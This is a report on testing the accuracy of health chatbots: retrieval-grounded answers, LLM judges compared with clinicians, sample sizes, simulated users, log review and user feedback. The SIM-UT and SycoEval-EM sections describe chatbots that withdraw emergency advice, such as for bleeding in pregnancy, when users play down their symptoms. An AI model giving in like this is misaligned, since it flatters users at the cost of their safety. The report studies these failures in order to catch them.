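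Models did less well when they answered in free text. Feldman and colleagues gave each model up to 15 passages and had an LLM judge rate the answers. Most of the medium and large models gave complete and clear answers about 90% of the time or more. But the judge rated at most 64% of any model's answers faithful, meaning they contained no advice or information beyond the official passage. The judge's ratings of factual accuracy barely matched those of human reviewers, so the test doesn't reliably show how many answers were correct.

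This 64% is not comparable with the 74% that o1 scored in 2025, because the models and the judge were different, so it doesn't show that documents made the answers worse. The earlier judge was also given several related passages and gave one overall verdict, whereas the later one checked faithfulness against a single passage.

### Why models add advice that nobody asked for

Suppose a care home manager asks how long to watch for new scabies cases. One passage in the library gives the answer, 12 weeks. The search returns that passage and 14 others, on subjects such as treating residents, washing bedding and informing families. The model gives the right period and then adds advice on bedding. Everything in the answer comes from official documents, but the judge fails it because the passage on monitoring doesn't mention bedding.

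Extra guidance from official documents is often harmless and sometimes welcome, but it becomes risky when it is meant for someone else, such as a clinician, a different age group or a person with a different infection. A pregnant woman who asks about a headache might get the right warning signs followed by a painkiller dose from a passage about adults in general. Even when every recommendation is suitable for her, the extra ones make it harder to find the one she needs.

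The order of the passages affects how much a model adds to the answer. Feldman and colleagues found that faithfulness fell sharply as the right passage moved down the list, while completeness fell only a little. If the right passage ranks eighth, the model reads seven others first and tends to draw on them too. It still finds the answer but adds advice on related subjects.

An operator could supply fewer passages, but the right one might then be missing. The best search method ranked the right passage in the top five for 97% of questions and in the top ten for 99%. Over 10,000 questions, the right passage would be missing about 300 times with five passages and about 100 times with ten. In the multiple-choice test, most models did best with three to five passages. Feldman and colleagues didn't test so few passages with free-text answers, where the effect on added advice would matter most.

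### Questions the library doesn't cover

PubHealthBench tests a document library under favourable conditions. The team wrote every question from a passage in the library, so the library always contains the answer. Each question also had to include all the necessary context, such as the disease and the group of people concerned. Someone who types "headache and blurry vision" gives almost none of that context.

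The test counts only one passage as right for each question, which can make the chatbot look worse than it is. The judge can't check the rest of the library, so it may reject an addition that another official document fully supports. The share of answers that stay within official guidance could therefore be well above 64%. The test can also overstate how well the search would work in practice, because it never requires a model to combine several passages. The Indian chatbot's search missed most of the needed material when questions called for several passages.

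The studies therefore don't show what a chatbot does when the library has no answer. It should say so and refer the person elsewhere, but the model may instead misapply the closest passage or answer from what it learned in training. Either kind of answer could appear under the operator's name with a link to a real official page.

Questions that a service's library can't answer are common enough to matter. At CataractBot's rate of "I don't know" replies to medical questions, a service that received 10,000 questions would have about 900 of them. If its model answered a third of those anyway, 300 people would get advice without an official basis. On the other 9,100 questions, an error rate of 0.5%, the best multiple-choice result, would produce about 45 wrong answers. Answering questions that the library doesn't cover, which PubHealthBench doesn't test, could therefore easily cause more errors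 than getting the covered questions wrong.

### When documents help and when they don't

Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on what the model already knows and on what the library contains. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) compared four search engines and seven language models on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treatment works for a disease. Between 50% and 70% of the search results gave the correct answer, and most of the others gave no clear answer. Among pages that did answer, 80% to 90% were right. The language models were right about 80% of the time. In an interview for *Vaccine information* (Finnegan, 2025), Fernández-Pichel put their error rate at 10% to 15% and called it too high for medical advice.

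The team then gave five of the models passages from Google's top results. The weakest, an early version of GPT-3, improved from 36% to more than 70% on one set of questions. On questions about COVID-19, which the models already answered well, four of the five did worse with a passage than without one. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, since each set had only 50 questions.

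Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they gave the models three passages at once and counted how many of the passages were correct. With three correct passages, the models hardly ever answered incorrectly. With three incorrect ones, their accuracy dropped sharply, especially on two of the three sets of questions. Retrieval made the models follow whatever passages they received, so the accuracy of their answers depended largely on the quality of the library.

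Search engines also did badly on the questions that every model got wrong. For the COVID-19 questions, about 53% of the top ten results were correct overall, but only 6% were correct for the hardest questions. A model that searches the web is therefore likely to find the same misconceptions it learned in training. This supports using vetted documents instead of the open web, particularly for difficult subjects. A carefully chosen library could correct the misconceptions, unless the official documents contain the same errors.

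Doctors have compared answers with and without documents in two specialist fields, with opposite results. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested GPT-4o-mini on 85 questions about German guidelines for diseases of the brain's blood vessels. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers. The model was correct 20.0% of the time from memory and 57.6% with the guidelines. With the guidelines, 15.3% of its answers were still plainly wrong, down from 32.9%.

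The other study, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, used 100 questions from the public about eye health. When the model drew on documents, its average score for attributing evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, but its accuracy score fell from 3.52 to 3.23. The drop in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

The contents of the libraries may explain much of the difference. The German library held the guidelines that the questions were about, and the model could reproduce little of their content without it. The eye-health library held about 66,000 abstracts from research journals and only 24 practice guidelines. An abstract on a new surgical technique is a poor basis for advice on itchy eyes, and it may displace a good answer that the model would have given without it. Adding documents alone also did not improve correctness in the Indian four-way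 comparison. These studies used older models and different scoring methods, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It suggests that operators should build a library from guidance written for the people who will ask the questions, and leave out other material even if it is reputable.

### A chatbot with two kinds of sources

People with a disease often want to hear from other patients as well as doctors. *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes CanAnswer, a Chinese chatbot about colorectal cancer that offers both but keeps them separate. GPT-4o writes the answers from 24 questions and answers prepared by a medical team and 2,048 from Dingxiang Doctor, a website whose doctors check the content. If users ask for a real-life example, the chatbot shows a patient's post from the social network RED, with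 a warning that nobody has verified it scientifically.

This separation matters because a model could accurately summarise a patient's mistaken belief. If the posts were in the same library as the doctors' answers, that summary would look just like medical advice. Keeping the posts separate at least lets a reader see whose view it is.

The warning is needed because Yuan and colleagues chose the posts largely by popularity. They took up to 30 posts on each of nine subjects, based on likes, comments, shares and saves, then removed advertisements by hand, which left 246 posts. They cite research that links popularity with quality, but a frightening or miraculous story can also attract many likes. They don't describe any medical check of the individual posts.

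Twenty-four people who knew little about the disease took part in a test of CanAnswer. Half used CanAnswer for about 30 minutes, while the others used the two websites, the 24 prepared answers and an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot. Afterwards, CanAnswer's users recalled an average of 5.2 facts, compared with 3.3 in the other group. They also rated the information as more reliable, at 6.0 out of 7 compared with 5.2. But they did no better on a knowledge test, scoring 103.8 out of 115 compared with the other group's 105.4.

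Both groups got about 90% of the available points, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. CanAnswer also suggested follow-up questions and organised the subject into topics, and these features alone could explain the better recall. Nobody scored the chatbot's answers for correctness, so the study is better evidence that people trust such a chatbot than that its answers are correct.

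### What grounding secures and what would settle the rest

A document library gives an operator some control. Staff can correct a single passage when guidance changes, which they can't do with a fact inside a general model. When someone reports a wrong answer, staff can also check which passages the model received to see whether the error came from the document, the search or the model.

Neither UK study tested how well this control works when guidance changes. About 31% of the original questions came from documents that the government had updated during 2024, after training had ended for many of the models. But some of those updates were minor, and the models could often answer correctly from their training anyway. An operator can run a stricter test on a private copy of its chatbot by changing "12 weeks" to "10 weeks" in the scabies passage and asking the question again. If the answer is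 still 12 weeks, the model is answering from its training and may also give outdated answers after a real update.

To find out whether official documents make answers more correct, researchers need to ask the same model the same questions with and without the documents. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* uses this design for questions on a German guideline for mouth cancer, with an automated judge that isn't shown which answers were produced using the guideline. For a public chatbot, the questions should be real messages, including vague ones and ones that the documents can't answer. Clinicians should grade whether each answer is true and suits the person, using all current guidance instead of a single passage. They should also count an answer as a success when the chatbot correctly says it can't answer.

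For such a test to reliably detect a fall in seriously wrong answers from 5% to 3%, clinicians would need to grade about 1,500 answers from each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The test should also use current models. Feldman and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models of 2026, whose training already covers much of the published guidance. For those models, a library may add little on settled subjects and be most useful for local rules and recent changes.

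## Whether accuracy checks find the errors that matter

An operator has to find out how often its chatbot gives wrong answers and how much harm they could do, whether or not the chatbot uses a document library. Different checks reveal different failures. Before launch, staff can ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions, have experts review a sample of its answers, have an LLM judge grade many more, and run conversations with simulated users. After launch, they can also read logs of real conversations.

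| Check | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Wrong facts, outdated advice and missed emergencies that its writers thought of | Subjects and wordings nobody included |
| Expert review of a sample | Missing qualifiers and advice that doesn't suit the person | Rare errors, and mistakes the experts share |
| LLM judge | Additions to the supplied documents, and plain yes-or-no behaviour | Missing warnings and errors in the documents |
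| Simulated users | Good advice that the chatbot later withdraws, and dead ends in the software | Behaviour the designers didn't imagine |
| Review of live logs | Unexpected subjects, real spelling and mixed languages | Rare errors among thousands of harmless answers, and what the person did next |

A fixed question set is the easiest check to repeat after every change. But developers fix the failures that the set reveals, so the score can rise without any improvement on other questions. An operator can guard against this by reserving some questions for the final test.

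Testers should also ask each question several times, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If a chatbot misses a particular emergency in one out of five attempts, a single run has an 80% chance of not revealing the problem. Even five runs would fail to reveal it about a third of the time.

### How many answers experts have to read

Experts can notice problems that no list of questions or criteria anticipated, but they have time to check only a small share of the answers. Experts who rated 59 answers for Jha and colleagues found two serious correctness problems (3.4%). With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 11.7%. They found no serious safety problems, but the true rate of those could still be as high as 6.1%, or 610 in every 10,000 answers.

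A short calculation shows how much a clean sample can prove. Suppose a share p of all answers is seriously wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is acceptable is 1 - p, and the chance that all n answers in a sample are acceptable is (1 - p)ⁿ. The highest plausible error rate is the one at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p, so:

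p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 59 answers it gives 5.1%, slightly less than the 6.1% that Jha and colleagues obtained with a more cautious formula.

| Answers read, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors still possible in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.1% | 510 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

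To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are seriously wrong, experts have to read about 3,000 answers without finding a serious error. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. If they find one serious error, they need to read about 4,700 answers to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 6,300. Small samples will usually miss errors this rare. If 1 in 1,000 answers is seriously wrong, a sample of 59 has only a 6% chance of including one.

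The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the experts recognise every serious error. If they miss one in five, they need to read 3,750 answers instead of 3,000. The sample also has to come from the chatbot the public will use, which was only partly true of the 59 Indian answers.

The definition of a serious error also affects which errors a check finds. Jha and colleagues counted a problem as serious if the experts' average score was at least 2.5 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). If two experts gave an answer the worst score and a third gave it the best, the average would be 2.33 and the problem wouldn't count as serious. Sixteen of the 59 answers had only one reviewer. An operator looking for dangerous answers would do better to have the group discuss every answer that any expert considers dangerous.

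Emergencies need a separate sample. If 2% of messages are emergencies, 3,000 randomly chosen messages include only about 60. Even if the chatbot missed none of those 60, evaluators could conclude only that it probably misses fewer than 5% of emergencies.

The problems reviewers notice also depend on the criteria they are given. The Indian team began with four broad ones: correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural fit. The experts kept commenting on problems that fitted none of these, so the team tried 13 narrower criteria, found that they overlapped too much to score consistently, and settled on eight. One covers whether the chatbot gave specific advice before asking for a missing detail it needed, and another covers whether it answered a message it should have referred.

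### Telling agreement from luck

Many teams use an LLM judge because it can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to read a few. They first need to know whether its verdicts match those of experts. The percentage of answers that the judge and an expert both mark the same way, as acceptable or unacceptable, can mislead them.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
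| Expert accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Expert rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good, but the judge caught only two of the ten bad answers. Two people who each accepted 90% of answers at random would agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters improve on that chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

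A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, kappa is (0.84 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82), or 0.11. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with this expert 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0. If the expert and the judge each rejected half the answers, 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

Experts also disagree with one another, so nobody should expect a judge's kappa to reach 1. The fairest comparison is with the kappa between two experts who rate the same answers.

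### How far LLM judges match people

Feldman and colleagues made this comparison in their study of UK public health guidance. Two reviewers and an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, rated the same 100 answers. The table shows the kappa for each pair of raters.

| Criterion | Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | Judge and reviewer 1 | Judge and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
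| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge agreed with each reviewer on faithfulness at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, but its agreement with them on factual consistency (whether the answer states the guidance accurately and keeps its meaning) was little better than chance. The kappas are imprecise because they are based on 100 answers. For factual consistency, the judge's true kappas with the two reviewers could be as high as 0.27 and 0.37, and the kappa between the reviewers could be as low as 0.27. The judge probably does agree with the reviewers less than they agree with each other on this measure, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

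Kappa can be low because nearly all the answers are good, but that can't fully explain the judge's low kappa, since the two reviewers rated the same answers and had a much higher one. An operator using this judge would learn whether its chatbot adds material to the guidance, but very little about whether it gets the guidance wrong.

In the Indian study, early versions of the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. Jha and colleagues found that this was because the judge penalised the chatbot for saying "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong. If developers had tuned the chatbot to score well with this judge, it would have learned to guess more often and to rely less on local guidance.

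The team then gave the judge the retrieved passages and told it to check the answer's claims against them instead of relying on its own knowledge. Its verdicts came much closer to the experts' preferences. A later comparison measured agreement on correctness using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.31 between the judge and the experts, and 0.45 between the experts themselves.

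The judge looks better on another measure from the same comparison. Its correctness score was within half a point of the experts' average for 81% of answers, and an individual expert's score was that close to the other experts' average for 78%. But most answers were good, so a judge that gave every answer a high score would often be close too. Jha and colleagues use the judge to compare versions during development and leave the final assessment of safety to clinicians.

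A judge that checks claims against the retrieved passages can't detect that a passage is wrong or that the search missed the most important one.

AI judges are especially poor at detecting omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested three models as judges of whether medical answers were complete, using 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health and 1,281 from HealthBench. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of complete from incomplete answers. Clinicians using the judges to choose which answers to review would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

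Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of symptoms that should make her stop. A developer who followed the judge's comment would have lengthened the answer without adding the clinician's warning.

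The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Models also did part of the reference work. GPT-4.1 decided whether the HealthBench answers met the clinicians' criteria, and GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons.

These results seem to conflict with the UK study, where the judge was fairly good at assessing completeness. The likely explanation is that the UK judge had the official passage and a model answer, so it only had to check whether the key points were there. The judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested usually had to work out what a good answer should contain.

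A judge can also rate chatbots too highly. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), the judge, GPT-5 Mini, rated 61 of 88 conversations as strong, while the medically trained reviewers' final count was 42. The chatbots' success rate would be 69% by the judge's ratings, compared with 48% by the reviewers'. The study reports 86.2% overall agreement between the judge and the reviewers, but it counts a match with either of two reviewers as agreement. On the accuracy of evidence, the judge matched one reviewer 65% of the time and the other 63%, but matched at least one of them 81% of the time.

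In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health assistants for patients, a panel of LLM judges tended to be stricter than clinicians. The panel agreed with clinicians least on clinical safety, where its score was within one point of theirs 79% of the time.

When dangers are rare, a judge can miss many of them and still have a low overall error rate. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that its judge, GPT-4o, underestimated the risk in 61 of 1,350 comparisons with clinicians, or 4.5%. In each of those 61 cases, a clinician had seen a high potential for harm. Most of the 1,350 comparisons probably involved no such danger, since the judge gave the high-harm rating only 21.8% of the time. If clinicians gave that rating about as often, they gave it in roughly 290 comparisons, and the judge underestimated the risk in about a fifth of those.

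LLM judges do best on simple questions about what happened in a conversation. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. On 95 conversations, the majority verdict of three LLM judges agreed with two clinicians (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94) about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.94). The judges were less reliable at telling a proper refusal from an evasive reply.

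*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews recent studies of medical judges and concludes that developers should validate a judge separately for each criterion. In one of those studies, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining several judges helped little. This suggests that operators should replace "Is this answer safe?" with narrower questions, such as "Does the answer tell the user to seek care today?"

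### Simulated users who play down their symptoms

A chatbot can give good advice and then withdraw it a few messages later, which a test of single answers can't show. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that organisations run on WhatsApp. One helps teachers and parents in South Africa respond to children's hearing problems, and another coaches women with diabetes in Kenya. The third checks whether people in India can safely join a breathing rehabilitation programme.

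Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the users, each with a persona, such as a single mother with little access to a clinic, and a scenario, such as bleeding during pregnancy. Local experts compared the personas with real conversations until they found them realistic. The team had to script resistance because simulated users are otherwise too cooperative. Each simulated user exchanged up to ten messages with the chatbot, revealing symptoms gradually, and Claude then graded the conversation against criteria written by local experts. The tests covered more than 5,000 turns, with versions of the chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's medical model MedGemma.

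One Kenyan scenario involved a woman 30 weeks pregnant with a headache and blurry vision. The chatbots generally recognised such emergencies at first, but they began to make mistakes when users played down their symptoms without adding any medical facts. When a woman at 32 weeks whose baby was moving less than usual pointed out that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot dropped its advice to seek care and told her that a couple of small movements can be normal. Another chatbot agreed that bleeding at 18 weeks was usually no problem if it had followed sex and stopped quickly.

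At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed its instructions and the software around the model, it did so in all nine. In the bleeding scenario, the simulated woman said there was very little blood, it had nearly stopped, she didn't want to waste the hospital's time, she felt no pain, her partner was at work, and websites called spotting common. The chatbot told her to go to hospital each time.

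Some failures came from the software rather than the model. In one conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about a new mother's blood pressure, and the software closed the session when she sent a polite reply. In another, the chatbot referred a woman to a clinician and the software then returned her to the main menu, so neither the model nor a person received her next message, which was about voices telling her to harm her baby. Rewording the model's instructions couldn't fix these problems, and a reviewer who read only the text could easily have blamed the model.

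MedGemma directed every English conversation in the Indian programme correctly, but in Hindi and in mixtures of Hindi and English it repeatedly missed short phrases, such as "only for a week", that could determine whether someone was eligible.

The transcripts leave little doubt that the chatbots withdrew emergency advice, but the evidence that the developers fixed the problem is weaker. Nine successes in nine scenarios are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%, and the developers had based their repairs on the earlier failures. In the first three rounds, a faulty test setup let the Kenyan chatbot carry information from one simulated user to the next, and it once addressed a farmer as a new mother. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fixing the test setup.

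The changes only partly fixed the South African chatbot. Afterwards, it refused seven times to say that a child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it never advised anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon. Experts also disagreed about what counted as a failure. When the Kenyan chatbot sent a woman with vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of emergency care, the testers called this one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the testing tool or for organisations involved in running the chatbots.

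Simulation is still worthwhile because it saves time. A round of 19 to 37 scenarios took a few hours, and Mittal and colleagues estimate that testing by hand would have taken weeks. They also say that operators must keep monitoring real conversations after launch, because a finite set of invented users can't cover everything people write.

### Looking for missed errors in real conversations

Live logs contain the short, misspelled and unexpected messages that test writers struggle to imitate. Their main drawback is that serious errors are scattered among thousands of ordinary exchanges. Reviewers who check only the exchanges that triggered an alarm will miss any emergency that didn't trigger one.

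In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 200 emergencies, the Indian chatbot would miss 27 of the emergencies. These would be among the roughly 8,360 messages that raised no alarm. A clinician who read 300 of those messages at random would have nearly a 40% chance of finding none of the missed emergencies.

Targeted sampling makes reviewers more likely to find missed emergencies. If a simple search for symptom words selects a quarter of the 8,360 messages but keeps 24 of the 27 missed emergencies, a clinician who reads 300 of the selected messages has about a 3% chance of finding none. Staff can also look for people who repeated their question, conversations in which the advice became less urgent, and questions for which the chatbot's search found no close match.

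A targeted sample can't give the overall error rate, because staff chose the messages for being risky. It also leaves out emergencies that people describe in words nobody thought to search for. An operator therefore needs a smaller random sample as well. Neither sample can include people who gave up before they described their symptoms.

### What a test report should include

Other organisations can learn from a test only if its report describes what the testers did. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They had reviewed 137 early studies of health advice from chatbots. Fewer than 40% gave basic details such as the test date or the number of prompts, and most didn't give enough information to identify the model.

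A total of 531 people rated possible items for the checklist in two rounds, and a panel of 48 experts agreed on the final version. It has 12 items with 39 parts. Several of them bear directly on whether a reader can trust a reported error rate:

- the name, version and date of the model and the chatbot
- the exact prompts, the dates of the test, and whether each prompt started a new conversation
- every answer the chatbot gave
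- the standard for a correct answer, who did the grading, and whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading
- how the researchers chose the sample size, and whether they tested if answers stayed the same when repeated
- any harmful, biased or misleading answers

Six journals published the CHART guideline at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting standards for health research. Studies now follow it, but full reporting doesn't make a test large or realistic. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* used CHART to report on five chatbots that each answered 61 standalone questions. By the rule of three, a chatbot that made no errors on those 61 questions could still have a true error rate as high as about 5%.

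Results also go out of date. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, another study that follows CHART, limits its findings to the period in which the researchers questioned the chatbots. Huo and colleagues describe CHART as a guide to reporting rather than a tool for judging quality. It sets no minimum sample, and it doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. Its list of details is still a useful template for an operator's own records, because staff can't tell whether a new version of the chatbot is worse unless they know exactly what they tested before.

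### A sound testing routine and its blind spots

A careful operator would combine the checks so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses:

1. Clinicians write a private question set from real messages, including at least 300 varied emergencies and some questions the chatbot should decline. Staff run each question several times and keep part of the set for the final test.
2. Simulated users hold long conversations in every language the service offers. Some play down their symptoms, change the subject or say thank you before the problem is resolved. After repairs, staff use new scenarios as well as the old ones.
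3. At least two experts independently review a random sample of answers without knowing which version wrote them. They discuss every answer that either of them considers dangerous.
4. Staff compare the LLM judge with experts on each criterion. They use it to compare versions and choose answers for review, and experts also read some of the answers it passes.
5. After launch, clinicians read a random sample and a targeted sample of conversations every week, and the mistakes they find become new test questions.

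An expert who reads 60 randomly chosen answers a week will have read more than 3,000 in a year. If none is seriously wrong, that supports the claim that serious errors averaged fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers over the year. It doesn't support the same claim about the latest version, because the model, the instructions and the documents will probably have changed during the year. The operator therefore needs to repeat the fixed questions and simulated conversations after each change.

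This routine would still miss some errors. A dangerous answer that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of 3,000, though a large service might give it every week. The experts, the judge and the question set usually rely on the same official guidance, so a mistake in that guidance could pass every check. Reviewers also read each answer calmly and with medical training, so they may approve an instruction that a frightened person would misread.

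## Whether user feedback reveals wrong answers

People who don't know the answer to their own question often can't tell when a chatbot has got it wrong. If users reliably reported mistakes, the operator would have a check on the whole service at very little cost, because users see every answer, including the rare dangerous ones that a sample of 3,000 would probably miss.

### How a feedback loop works

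A feedback loop is the process by which ratings, reports and conversation logs lead to changes in the chatbot. Suppose the pregnant woman who writes "headache and blurry vision" receives an approved text about tired eyes. She might tap a thumbs-down button, report the problem, ask again in different words or simply leave. A complete loop would handle her reaction in five steps:

1. The software stores her reaction with the whole conversation and the version of the chatbot she used. It also stores any question the chatbot couldn't answer.
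2. Staff sort the reactions into types, such as a missing subject, an unclear sentence or a possible medical error. A possible missed emergency goes to a clinician the same day.
3. The clinician reads the conversation and decides whether the answer was wrong.
4. Staff fix the cause. In this case they would add her wording to the emergency rules, but other cases might call for a new passage in the library or a change to the model's instructions.
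5. Staff ask the question again in several wordings and repeat the fixed test questions, because a repair can spoil an answer that used to be right.

A children's hospital in Singapore follows a similar process for its Urgent Paediatric Advice Line (UPAL), a rule-based chatbot for parents. *Experience developing a pediatric medical chatbot in Singapore* (Min, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard where the clinical team can read chat logs and users' comments. The team meets the software company regularly to decide on updates. The teams behind Jennifer and Chloe also used their logs to decide what to add.

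Sorting feedback matters because the same reaction can have different causes. Sachdeva and colleagues traced 37.5% of CataractBot's "I don't know" replies to gaps in the library, 29% to questions about the patient's own case and 22% to unclear or incomplete questions. Adding text to the library would fix only the gaps. Answering questions about a patient's own case requires access to hospital records, and handling unclear or incomplete questions requires a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question.

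In this kind of loop, experts use users' reactions to find answers to check, then decide what to change. A developer can instead use the ratings to train the model to write more of the kind of answer people liked, but then nobody checks whether a popular answer is true. CataractBot's team was cautious even with corrections from its own experts. The senior surgeon kept 85 of 290 out of the library and edited about half of the rest.

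### What users notice

Users are good at showing an operator what its chatbot doesn't cover. UPAL's team responded to parents' questions and comments by adding advice on rashes, injuries, infant feeding and testicular torsion, an emergency in which the blood supply to a testicle is cut off.

User feedback also shows how people describe their symptoms. *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* tested the symptom checker Ada in a doctor's waiting room in Britain. Patients often misspelled words, and Ada couldn't interpret many of the phrases they typed. Its developers then added spelling correction and software that learns a new phrase after a few people have entered it. Learning from users makes sense here because they know best how they talk about a symptom.

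Logs can reveal language problems even if nobody complains. CataractBot replied "I don't know" to 27% of spoken questions and 19% of questions in Indian languages because of weaknesses in its speech recognition and translation. Some people also repeated a question it had failed to answer. One patient's relative asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine suggested questions in search of an answer.

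New rumours often reach a chatbot before the experts who write its content hear of them. HealthBuddy+ included a tool for reporting rumours, which experts checked against current research, according to UNRIC, a United Nations information centre. Rambaud and colleagues add that staff in Uzbekistan turned users' questions into social media posts that filled gaps in public information.

People can also sometimes recognise a factual error if they have another source to compare it with. *Evaluating User Experience With a Chatbot Designed as a Public Health Response* reports that some Brazilians interviewed at the end of 2020 noticed outdated or missing information about COVID-19. The chatbot had nothing about the vaccines that were on their way. Users also quickly discover a wrong phone number when they dial it, even if a medical expert approved it. They are much less likely to spot a wrong dose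 or a missing warning.

### What the complaints contain

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. Users mark down 20% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, perhaps because they find a right answer too long or don't like what it advises. That makes 10 wrong answers and 95 right ones marked down. Only about one in ten of the marked-down answers is wrong, and the other 40 wrong answers go unmarked.

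The table shows how the result changes with users' ability to recognise errors. In every row, they mark down 10% of the right answers.

| Share of wrong answers marked down | Complaints | Complaints that point to an error | Errors nobody marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%: errors are easy to see | 125 | 30 (24%) | 20 |
| 20%: users recognise some errors | 105 | 10 (10%) | 40 |
| 10%: users can't tell right from wrong | 100 | 5 (5%) | 45 |
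| 4%: users like the wrong answers better | 97 | 2 (2%) | 48 |

The complaints in the second row are still worth reading. A clinician who read all 105 would find 10 errors, compared with about 5 in a random sample of the same size. But most of the errors are among the 895 answers that no one complained about, so the operator also has to sample those.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of progress. If staff corrected all 50 errors, all 1,000 answers would be right, but users would still mark down 10% of them, and complaints would fall only from 105 to 100. If staff instead made the right answers more pleasant to read and halved the complaints about them, the total would fall to about 58 with all 50 errors uncorrected.

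Real services may receive even less feedback than in this example. Only 6% to 7% of UPAL's users rated a session that the chatbot had handled alone. At 7%, users would rate only three or four of the 50 wrong answers, whether or not they recognised the mistake. Of 57,302 UPAL sessions between 2022 and 2024, 1.8% ended with a negative comment, and some of those comments described the information as too generic. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) reports a higher rate, 13% of chats, for a tool that health staff use to search patient data. Several of the complaints were about requests the tool doesn't support, such as editing a user account, not accuracy.

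People also react within the conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked every user message after the first in 109 general chatbot conversations for praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the reply was wrong, correcting it, and asking for something it left out. Later in the conversations, more than half of users' messages contained such feedback.

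Software could search a health chatbot's logs for these reactions, but it would miss some. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. Newer models probably do better. Silence is harder to interpret. Min and colleagues assume that people who left UPAL without commenting had got what they needed, but a parent may also leave because the chatbot didn't help or because the child has suddenly got worse.

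### Whether readers recognise a poor medical answer

The worked example assumes that users recognise some errors. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in the journal *NEJM AI*) tested how well people do this. The researchers took 150 questions from an online forum where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

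In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, with one answer per question, and did not know who had written the answers. They imagined they were the patient and rated each answer, including how much they trusted it and how willing they were to follow its advice, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trust | Willingness to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
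| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

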